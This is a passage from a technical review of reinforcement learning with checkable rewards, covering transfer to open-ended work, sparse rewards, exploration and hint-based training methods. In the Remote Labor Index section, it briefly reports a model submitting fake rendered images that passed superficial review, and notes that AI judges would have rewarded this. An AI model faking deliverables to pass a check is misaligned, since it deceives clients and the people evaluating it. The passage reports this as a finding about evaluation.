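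The philosopher Toby Ord also expects weak transfer, with performance levelling off at a lower point on tasks outside the training set, partly because a single pass or fail gives so little information about a long attempt.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. One round of rejections is evidence of a gap, but not that the gap is growing.

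*“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) is the most optimistic of the four. Todd thinks sceptics confuse AI being worse at hard-to-check tasks with AI improving slowly at them, and puts these tasks only a couple of years behind. Todd argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so standard training techniques should still work on these tasks but take longer, and that some skill also transfers from tasks that are easier to check. Todd allows that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing.

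A growing gap and a constant lag can both be real at the same time. In this invented example, the hard-to-check task follows exactly the same path as the checkable one, two years later:

| | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable task | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Hard-to-check task | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| Gap | 22 points | 46 points | 22 points |

In year 2, Kapoor and colleagues would be right that the gap had doubled, and Todd would also be right that it was about to shrink. If Ord is right about a plateau, the first two columns could look the same, but in year 4 the hard-to-check task might be stuck at 40%.

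### Experiments that isolate transfer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 maths problems. One version was trained by GRPO, with a reward for correct answers, and the other by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from a larger model. The GRPO version's average maths score rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following formatting instructions, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. The fine-tuned version's average on those four tests fell to 21.1% after training on solutions that included the larger model's long reasoning.

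Huan and colleagues summarize this with a Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in maths. The index was 29.3% for the GRPO version on the four tests. Most of that comes from one test, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%, a relative gain of 182%. The relative gains on the other three tests were between 1% and 14%, and without the outlier the index would be about 5%. The base model may have scored as low as 10% because it often failed to answer in the expected format, which almost any training would fix.

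Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found worse results in *Breaking Barriers*, which compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere, where individual changes ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Because the models also differed in data and algorithms, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model themselves, using 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on maths also improved code scores, but it lowered scores on a group of tests covering medicine, law, finance and fact-checking.

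They conclude that poor transfer is inherent to the training method. It may not be, because when they repeated the maths run on a Llama model, it gained 6.47 points in maths and 1.41 elsewhere. The starting model may matter more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned to reason from a stronger model's examples, so it may have had few general habits left to learn, whereas Huan and colleagues started from a model that had only finished pre-training. The effect of training on other subjects also varies by subject. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), maths and science scores were more vulnerable to it than logic and puzzle scores were.

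All of these tests have answer keys, including the ones on law and medicine. They measure transfer from one checkable subject to another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, went further and tested open-ended conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with one algorithm and 5,000 prompts per run, and varied only the prompts and the reward. Judge models scored the two conversation benchmarks on the right:

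| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | preference model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions in many subjects | checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions in many subjects | preference model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | preference model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

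Maths training with a checker produced 45% of the gain from direct chat training on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the shares were 43% and 59%. That is a lot of transfer, but a model fresh from pre-training is bad at chat, and part of the gain is probably just from learning to answer the question and stop.

The chat policy also improved on MATH500, almost as much as the maths policy did, although it never saw a reference answer. Better formatting can't explain much of this gain, because only 1.8% of the starting model's MATH500 answers had failed on format alone. Perhaps both kinds of training brought out abilities that the model already had. The maths policy, which was trained with a checker, did slightly better on AIME competition problems, scoring 14.3% against the chat policy's 11.7%.

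The comparison also offers some support for Ord's lower plateau. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a checker on 46 times as many web questions, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, no better than the small checker runs. More chat prompts did raise the score, from 34.8 with 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, though the runs with more prompts also got more updates. But the experiment is small. Replies could be at most 3,072 tokens long, and the models didn't use the extended reasoning that makes frontier models strong.

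The preference model that trained the chat policy may also favour the same kinds of answers as the judge. When Yin and colleagues switched to a different judge, the AlpacaEval scores dropped to 8.9 for the maths policy and 21.9 for the chat policy, so the chat policy still scored higher. They didn't rescore the starting model, so the transfer share under the second judge is unknown.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen are more pessimistic about maths training in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025). They trained models to reason at length before replying to everyday requests, using a preference model to reward the replies. These models scored far above four maths-trained models on chat and creative writing. But three of those four had learned from a stronger model's written solutions, the kind of training that did much damage in Huan and colleagues' experiment.

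The fourth, SimpleRL-Zoo, learned maths by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-7B, which Bhaskar and colleagues also trained directly:

| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.5 | 39.1 |
| After maths training (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 35.4 | 53.2 |
| After direct training | 54.0 | 54.0 |

By this comparison, maths training produced about 62% of the gain from direct training in chat and nearly all of it in creative writing. These shares are only rough estimates, because different teams trained the two policies on different data. The directly trained policy wasn't very good at creative writing either. Bhaskar and colleagues' best policy, which started from a fine-tuned Llama model, scored 84.3.

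Training on checkable tasks therefore seems to substantially improve the open-ended replies of models that have only been pre-trained. Laboratories care most about whether further maths and code training still improves the writing of a model that already converses well, and there is much less evidence about that.

### Trends in work that people judge

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis. Human reviewers compare each result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Half of the projects took the professionals more than 11.5 hours.

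When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later update, says the record rose to 4.17% with Claude Opus 4.6 and then to 16.1% with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

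Some of this progress came from changes in how the models were tested. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending faulty work back for revision. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of Fable 5's 240 projects, but its score would have been 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

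The evaluators also tried replacing the human reviewers with AI judges. The judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times, though they got the ranking roughly right. On one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake rendered images, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Training against such a judge would have rewarded the fake images.

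Legal work has improved quickly too. According to Todd, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports a top score of 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in corporate law, investment banking and consulting. How competent a legal agent looks thus depends heavily on the benchmark, so the change over time on one benchmark is more informative than either score.

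For philosophical reasoning, Todd cites LMCA, a benchmark from the non-profit Redwood Research with more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and the model both score each argument, and the model is graded on how closely its scores match theirs. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and expects models to match human experts in the first half of 2028. LMCA tests whether models can recognize a good argument, which is easier than coming up with one, but Todd reports similar progress on another Redwood test, in which people grade comments that models write on research notes.

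People who compare models' creative writing side by side also usually prefer newer models. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers chose AI-generated text over the work of authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. This is decent evidence about short-term appeal, though not of much use for judging whether a model can sustain a novel.

These trends are strong evidence against the view that AI is improving only at maths and code. They are weaker evidence against Patel's view, because a freelance project comes with a written brief and all the files, and the agents had 24 hours to finish.

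### Why the trends don't measure transfer

Laboratories train their models with preference models and rubrics as well as checkable rewards, often in the same run, and they keep improving pre-training. If a model gets better at legal drafting, the cause could be transfer from code, thousands of rubrics written by lawyers, or more legal text in pre-training, and outsiders rarely know which. A laboratory could find out by training two copies of a model, one with checkable rewards alone and one with preference models and rubrics added, and having people judge the work of both. Yin and colleagues did roughly this with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, using AI judges instead of people.

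Todd's forecast doesn't depend much on transfer, because Todd expects direct training to work on hard-to-check tasks too. Ord and Patel mainly doubt how far training on checkable tasks can go by itself. Human-judged scores could therefore keep rising for years without settling the disagreement about transfer.

Scoring a supposedly uncheckable task for a benchmark already makes it partly checkable, because someone must choose examples, decide what a good result looks like and find a way to compare results with that standard. LMCA's expert scores form an answer key that a developer could use as a training reward. Votes on creative writing are the same kind of data used to train preference models. Benchmarks will tend to leave out work for which nobody can agree on a standard, even though transfer to that work would be most valuable.

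Whether a task looks checkable can also depend on how good the models are. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes an experiment in which 12 models from a three-year period attempted the same research-reproduction task. The earliest attempts were so far from correct that a checker would have had nothing to grade. Finer measurement showed steady progress long before any model succeeded, while a pass/fail check would have shown only years of failure followed by sudden success.

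Epoch AI's *how close is ai to taking my job* recommends giving up some rigour to get closer to real work, by having AI attempt tasks that people regularly do in their jobs and repeating the test as models improve. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities.

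## Sparse rewards and problems no attempt solves

When every attempt fails a pass/fail check, progress is harder to measure, and training can stop altogether. In RLVR the policy generates its own rollouts, so the checker's verdict is the only new information it gets about the task. A verdict that was nearly certain in advance provides almost no information.

Information theory measures this in bits, with one bit for the result of a fair coin toss. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, a verdict carries on average

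$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 88 |

At a success rate of 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits of information and a fail only 0.014. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt, and about four fifths of that comes from the rare passes. The average is the same for a policy that succeeds 99% of the time.

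The 5.3 million verdicts on correctness in R1-Zero's training could have carried at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 0.66 megabytes, yet that training raised the model's AIME score about fivefold.

### The comparison with next-token prediction

Pre-training supplies far more information per token than reinforcement learning, as Toby Ord explains in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The training text contains the correct next token at every position. A model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the amount needed to pick one from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Once the model predicts text well, about 3 bits per token remain to be learned. When Ord wrote the essay, a reasoning rollout used more than 10,000 tokens and ended in one verdict, so it supplied less than 0.0001 bits per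 token. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses a million tokens per rollout, or less than one bit per million tokens.

Ord notes that these numbers are ceilings, and a model may learn less than the maximum from either kind of training. Partial credit would also raise the ceiling for RL. Bits differ in value too, and one that records whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always more relevant to the task than one that records the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord still expects such a large gap to have consequences, and the prediction of weak transfer depends partly on it.

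RL may work as fast as it does because each bit of its training signal is more useful than a bit from pre-training. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that RL can bring strong gains within ten updates, which is practically impossible in pre-training. Its explanation is that pre-training spreads its bits over every word of every text, and most of those words have little to do with solving the task, whereas a checker's verdict concerns only success.

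The essay's supporting evidence is less convincing. It notes that fine-tuning a policy on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning has a target at every token. But the policy generated those tokens itself, so they add no information beyond which rollouts passed. One fine-tuning step on newly sampled successes is the same as an RL update with an advantage of 1 for each successful rollout and 0 for each failed one. RL probably does better because it also makes failed rollouts less likely and samples new rollouts more often.

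### How much computation RL needs

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* tries to estimate how much computation RL needs in practice. OpenAI announced o1 with two charts of its AIME accuracy, one plotted against the computation spent on RL and the other against the computation spent on answering. Computation grows about 100-fold across each chart. Over that range, longer answers raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the computation instead of 100 times. OpenAI's training curve for the later model o3 is roughly consistent with this estimate, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

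Earlier research had found that 100 times more pre-training, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, is worth about 1,000 times more computation in answering. RL needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, so Ord estimates that it would need about 1,000,000 times more computation to match one such step. RL had seemed to give large gains for little computation only because it started from almost none. Once RL uses as much computation as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training computation by 5.5.

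Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that many of RL's gains come with longer and more expensive answers, but advises caution about the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, and the slopes are based on only a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, a newer training method had more than twice GRPO's slope. Doubling the slope would halve the number of factors of ten, reducing 10,000 to 100 and 1,000,000 to 1,000, so the estimate is too sensitive to be much use as a forecast.

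The cost of answering also falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach a similar score, at roughly a third of the cost despite its higher price per token. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the same capability becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, though it warns that the small models behind some of these savings may be less capable than their benchmark scores suggest.

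According to Lambert, RL now on balance takes more computation than pre-training, so the phase Ord described, when RL took little computation, is over. Progress has continued, for example on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Outsiders can't tell how much of this progress came from extra RL, but it counts against Ord's suggestion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence.

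### When every rollout fails

All of this assumes that the policy sometimes succeeds. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) The update from that problem is then zero, even if the policy wrote 80,000 tokens trying to solve it.

A group teaches something only if it contains both a success and a failure. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, give the probability of this for a group of $G$ rollouts:

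$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G.$$

| Success rate | Mixed group, 8 rollouts | Mixed group, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | practically 100% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% |

When successes are rare, the probability that a group of $G$ rollouts contains at least one is roughly $Gp$, where $p$ is the success rate per rollout, so doubling the group size roughly doubles both the chance of a success and the compute used. At a success rate of 0.1%, one success takes 1,000 rollouts on average. At 10,000 tokens each, that is 10 million tokens for a single problem. When a success occurs, GRPO gives it a large advantage.

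The share of problems that no attempt solves depends on the policy. Liao and colleagues trained three models on the same 15,000 maths problems with GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B never solved 40.2% of them during the whole run, compared with 10.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3% for Qwen3-4B, a newer model that had already been through a lot of RL.

That newer model also fails on harder problems. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, gave it 32 attempts at each problem in DAPO-MATH-17K, a standard training set, with up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. It solved fewer than half of the problems. Many training programs automatically drop problems that no attempt solves to save computation, so the policy never learns to solve them.

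Developers can raise the success rate before RL starts. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* says developers now "mid-train" models on text that resembles the behaviour they want, such as long sequences of tool calls, because ordinary internet text contains so little of it. Mid-training uses next-token prediction, which provides many bits of information per token, to improve the policy until some rollouts succeed. But developers need suitable examples to train on.

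### Searching more widely

Exploration means finding rollouts that earn a reward the policy doesn't yet reliably earn. Qu and colleagues tested several methods from older RL research for encouraging exploration, using problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt.

Even 128 failed attempts don't prove that a model's success rate on a problem is zero. A problem the model solves 1% of the time still has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. When the researchers retested the starting model on the hard set, it succeeded in 0.57% of attempts and solved about 7% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so some of the problems were very hard for it but not impossible.

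One standard remedy is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over more possible next tokens. It didn't increase the share of hard problems the policy solved. The policy's output became much more random early in training, and the policy never recovered.

Loosening GRPO's upper clipping limit, which restricts how much one update can raise the probability of a rare success, also failed to make more problems solvable and again made the output more random. Qu and colleagues think that a single large step towards unlikely tokens weakens the policy's usual behaviour without teaching it the new solution properly. Sampling words more randomly is also unlikely to produce a new idea for a proof, because the words still have to make sense together for thousands of tokens.

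A third approach trains for pass@k directly, so that the policy gets credit if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. This sounds ideal for hard problems, but the derivative shows the difficulty:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

When $p$ is small, this multiplies the ordinary update by almost $k$. If no rollout succeeds, the ordinary update is zero, so multiplying it changes nothing. In the experiments, larger values of $k$ led to fewer solved problems and a lower average reward. When a few rollouts succeeded, the objective gave some of the credit to failed ones to encourage variety, which made the successes stand out less.

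### Easy problems that get in the way

Practice on easier problems might teach skills that the policy can combine to solve harder ones. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with 256 that the starting model solved about 30% of the time. The policy improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off at a lower performance than it would have reached by training on the hard problems alone. A mixture with problems that the starting model solved about 60% of the time did worse.

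They explain this as "ray interference", a term from earlier RL research. Updates come from problems on which the model already earns some rewards, so it improves on those first. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, changes that help with easy problems can make the first success on a hard one even less likely.

An experiment with just two problems shows the effect more clearly. With only the hard problem to train on, the policy earned nothing for a long time, succeeded once by chance and then improved quickly. Adding an unrelated easy problem made it learn the hard one much more slowly. A closely related easy problem did far less harm. (The paper is inconsistent about whether it helped slightly or still slowed training down.)

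### Starting from part of a solution

*POPE*, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, gets the first successes by showing the policy the opening of a correct solution. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues took a human-written solution and cut it at several evenly spaced points. They tested the openings on the starting model and kept the shortest one that led to at least one correct answer. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. During training, half of the hard prompts included the opening and an instruction to continue from it, and the rest contained only the problem.

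The policy gets rewards only for its own continuations, as in ordinary RLVR, and never trains on the words of the human solution. The hope is that once it can finish the problem from a promising position, it only needs to reach a similar position by itself.

| Training problems | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
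| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard and 256 easy, with openings | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy, with openings | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

The openings helped most when the mixture contained many easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems, the openings raised pass@1 on the hard set from 2.2% to 14.0%. Some of the drop in hard-set performance in mixed runs may come from giving the hard problems a smaller share of the rollouts, but the openings reversed most of that drop.

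The policy trained on these same hard problems, so part of the improvement could come from learning their answers. The gains are smaller on the competitions, which are a cleaner test. With 1,000 easy problems, the openings added 0.1 points on AIME and 3.4 on HMMT, a harder student competition. Each competition has only 30 problems, so solving one more adds 3.3 points.

Fine-tuning the model to imitate the full human solutions worked much worse. It gave a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard set and lowered the AIME score from 48.1% to 33.9%. Human solutions differ in style from the model's own long reasoning, and imitating them seems to have disrupted the reasoning patterns that made the model good at maths.

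Another experiment helps explain why practice with the openings carries over to the plain problem. Qu and colleagues changed the instruction to forbid the policy from restating or reworking the opening. With this instruction, the policy solved more problems when it had the opening and fewer when it didn't. When the policy can go back over the given steps, it apparently practises reasoning that it can later produce from the start. The researchers expect the method to fail on problems that require knowledge the model lacks, because good direction would not be enough.

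### Where easier examples worked

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about easy problems. They used a puzzle in which ten branches, each ten points long, lead out from a central point. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given a list of the connections and had to give the path from the centre to the end of one branch. It never found a correct path.

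They trained it with a version of GRPO, with an objective that rewards at least one success among several attempts, and with two methods that give credit to individual steps. All four stayed at zero, though all of them could learn a version with three short branches, which the model solved about 20% of the time at the start. Step-level credit didn't help because these methods look for steps that change the chance of success, and that chance was zero everywhere. (One of them can borrow a stronger model to estimate it. This did produce a signal, but the policy's replies degenerated into repeated characters.)

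The researchers then made half of the training puzzles smaller, with five branches of five points each. With no other change, the policy learned to solve the large ones.

The smaller puzzles had to be the right kind:

| Added puzzles | Result on the ten-branch puzzle |
|---|---|
| Five branches, five points each | learned |
| Two branches, five points each | failed: the policy often tried only two branches |
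| Five branches, two points each | failed: the policy looked up the answer without searching |
| All three kinds | learned |

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including examples of every available difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which ones will teach the right skill.

The two studies probably conflict because they used different kinds of problems. Every puzzle can be solved by the same procedure, which is to follow a branch to its end, go back if it is the wrong one, and try the next. A policy trained only on five-branch puzzles could already solve about 65% of the ten-branch ones. Two competition problems may share no method, so learning some geometry does little to help with a number theory problem. The related pair in Qu and colleagues' two-problem experiment fits this explanation, as do the puzzles that were too easy to require a search.

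The starting points also differed. The puzzle policy got no reward when trained on the hard task alone, so easy examples had no progress to interfere with. Qu and colleagues' policy reached 13.6% when trained on the hard problems alone, and adding easy ones could slow that progress. It was also a stronger model that had probably already learned most of what easy maths problems could teach it.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. Researchers could do so by grouping maths problems by the technique they need and training on several levels of difficulty within each group. If shared technique is what matters, easy problems should help a model learn harder ones in the same group but interfere with learning those in other groups.

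### Hints that the policy writes itself

A hint, such as the opening of a solution, changes which rollouts the policy samples but not the reward rule. A rollout still gets a reward of 1 only if the checker accepts its answer, so hints don't bring back a learned proxy for quality. But if a hint gives away the answer, the policy can copy it and pass without solving the problem.

Liao and colleagues have the policy write its own hints. If all rollouts for a problem fail, the policy turns a reference solution into a short plan of the procedure, then attempts the problem again with the plan in the prompt. If every rollout still fails, it writes a more informative plan, up to a third level. The reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, so the method still depends on the problem having already been solved.

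The formula for mixed groups implies that a hint should bring the success rate close to 50%, where a mixed group is most likely. A hint that makes every rollout succeed is as useless as one that lets them all fail. The right strength changes as the policy improves. In the experiments, hints written by the current policy worked better than hints written before training, even when each problem had ten of the earlier hints. A rival method with hints from the much stronger GPT-5.2 scored slightly below plain GRPO on average.

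Training with self-written hints raised the average score on six maths benchmarks, with no hints at test time, above GRPO's by 2.0 points for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.3 for Qwen3-4B. Training took 2.3 times as long as GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, because the policy may have to attempt a problem at four hint levels. A lighter version, which sets the hint level from the previous pass through the data, took 1.2 times as long and gained 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively. GRPO got the same number of updates but less training time, so the comparison doesn't show that hints are the best use of the extra computation.

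A separate run used 4,500 problems for which the model had found no correct solution in earlier training. Plain GRPO improved the policy only slightly and then made it worse, perhaps because the policy overfitted to the few problems it could solve. Every kind of hint gave better results than plain GRPO.

### Training with a hint and answering without one

A policy trained with hints has to work without them once it is in use. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example of how this can fail. A policy can choose between a shortcut, which always succeeds with the hint and never without it, and a sound method, which succeeds 40% of the time either way. Training with the hint favours the shortcut because it succeeds more often, and the resulting policy then fails when the hint is removed.

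Training can suffer when rollouts are sampled with a hint but the policy is updated as if the prompt had not contained it. When Agrawal and colleagues tried this, the updates became erratic and the reward collapsed. Liao and colleagues tested a similar change, which lowered their average score from 59.2 to 56.5, so they keep the hint in the prompt during the update.

*Off-Context GRPO* removes the hint and corrects for its influence. It replaces GRPO's usual probability ratio with

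$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid g(x),\, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the plain problem and $g(x)$ is the problem with the hint. A token that the hint made much more likely gets less weight. One that the policy would have written anyway keeps a weight near 1.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that applying this correction to whole responses makes the update unbiased for the problem without the hint. Successes then get an average weight of $p/q$ and failures $(1-p)/(1-q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the success rates without and with the hint. If a hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, successes get an average weight of 0.002 and failures about 2. An exact correction brings back much of the original difficulty because it gives almost no weight to the successes the policy achieved with the hint.

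The training program corrects each token separately, so each correction is much smaller. A factor of 0.002 spread evenly over 500 tokens becomes about 0.988 per token. This probably explains why the method can learn from hinted successes at all, but the proof covers only the version that corrects the whole response at once.

For the experiments, Agrawal and colleagues collected 595 problems from the MATH set that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed in all 64 attempts, and made similar sets for two smaller models. The hints were openings of the reference solutions, cut at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their length. They ran their own version of *POPE* for comparison:

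| Model | Measure (pass@1) | GRPO | POPE | Off-Context GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Hard training problems | 1.0% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| | Average of three benchmarks | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.7% |
| 3 billion parameters | Hard training problems | 1.0% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| | Average of three benchmarks | 23.5% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | Hard training problems | 1.8% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
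| | Average of three benchmarks | 17.6% | 17.9% | 19.4% |

The corrected method had the best benchmark average at every model size, but it did worse than POPE on the problems the hints were for. The gap was especially clear with the 3-billion-parameter model, where POPE solved 6.1% of them and the corrected method solved 1.3%. This is expected, because the correction discounts hinted successes. The policy may have learned more about the particular training problems from POPE and more that was useful on other problems from the correction.

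Agrawal and colleagues argue that small models suffer most from the mismatch. With the smaller models, two uncorrected hint methods did worse than plain GRPO on average, but POPE, which is also uncorrected, did slightly better. Each small-model result also comes from a single run, compared with three for the largest model.

The correction adds almost no computation, but choosing the hints takes up to 40 trial rollouts per problem before training, eight at each of the five lengths. A version that chose the hints again at each training update needed up to six groups of 16 rollouts per problem each time and scored slightly lower, at 30.8%. Shorter hints are safer because the correction can become noisier as the hint gets longer.

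### Hints that don't need a solution

Most of these methods can't help with a problem that nobody has solved, because there is no solution to take a hint from. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses hints that only name a technique, such as "generating functions" or "the Pythagorean theorem". GPT-4o mini generated two for each problem, and nobody checked whether they were relevant. About half of the rollouts had one of these hints in the prompt, and the rest had none.

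If a particular solution has probability $p$, finding it takes $1/p$ attempts on average. A policy that usually tries algebra may hardly ever draw a diagram, but the right word in the prompt, used as a hint, can make it many times more likely to do so. Choosing hints at random worked better than always using the ones rated best, so their main benefit seems to be variety. To help the policy use the new approaches without hints, the training adds a term that makes successful hinted rollouts more likely without the hint and failed ones less likely. This term resembles the uncorrected update that collapsed in *Off-Context GRPO*, but it supplements an ordinary update that keeps the hint.

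Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and averaged pass@1 over five maths benchmarks:

| Method | Rollouts per problem | Average pass@1 | Training computation (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4% | 1.0 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7% | 4.2 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1% | 8.1 |
| Technique hints | 8 | 48.9% | 1.4 |

With eight rollouts, training with hints matched GRPO with 32 rollouts, using about a third of the computation. GRPO's drop at 64 rollouts is surprising because more rollouts should give a better estimate of which attempts are good. Lee and colleagues take the drop as a sign that simply sampling more is unstable, but the cause may also be settings that suit small groups and not large ones.

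Lee and colleagues trained on an ordinary mixture of problems, many of which the policy could already sometimes solve. The results show that naming techniques makes exploration more efficient on such a mixture. They didn't test whether it would be enough for problems like those in Qu and colleagues' hard set, where 128 attempts had all failed.

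## Whether training finds new solutions or sharpens old ones

Even without hints, ordinary RLVR trained Qu and colleagues' model to solve many hard problems that it had failed in every earlier attempt. Some of this looks like new ability, but the untrained model also solved a few of the problems when retested, so it could already find some of the solutions before training.

Sharpening raises the probability of answers that the base model could already sample, while discovery produces answers that it would practically never sample. If RLVR only sharpens, the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve, and a developer with a checker and enough computing power could get the same solutions by sampling the base model repeatedly. If RLVR also leads to discovery, further training could keep extending that limit.

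### How many attempts count as never

A language model gives every token some probability above zero, so it could in principle write any text. Saying that a model can never find a solution therefore requires a cut-off. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) treats a solution as within a model's reach if its probability is above a small threshold, which depends on how many attempts the researchers can make. For a 95% chance of finding a solution in $k$ attempts, its probability must be about $3/k$, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.04% for 8,192. A problem that takes 1,000 attempts on average will usually look impossible in a test with 128 attempts and easy to reach in one with 8,192.

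For this reason, researchers compare pass@k before and after training at large values of $k$. The two ends of the curve can move in opposite directions, as in this invented set of ten problems:

| Number of problems | Success rate before training | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 80% |
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.001% |

| Average over the ten problems | Before training | After training |
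|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 24% | 50% |
| pass@10 | 63% | 69% |
| pass@100 | 85% | 70% |
| pass@1000 | almost 100% | 70% |

Training doubled pass@1, but the model could no longer solve three of the ten problems. Correct solutions to those three were so rare that a group of eight rollouts seldom contained one, so training did little to preserve them while it strengthened whatever worked on the other problems. Training discovered nothing new in this example, because the base model could already solve all ten problems within 1,000 attempts.

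### Where base models catch up

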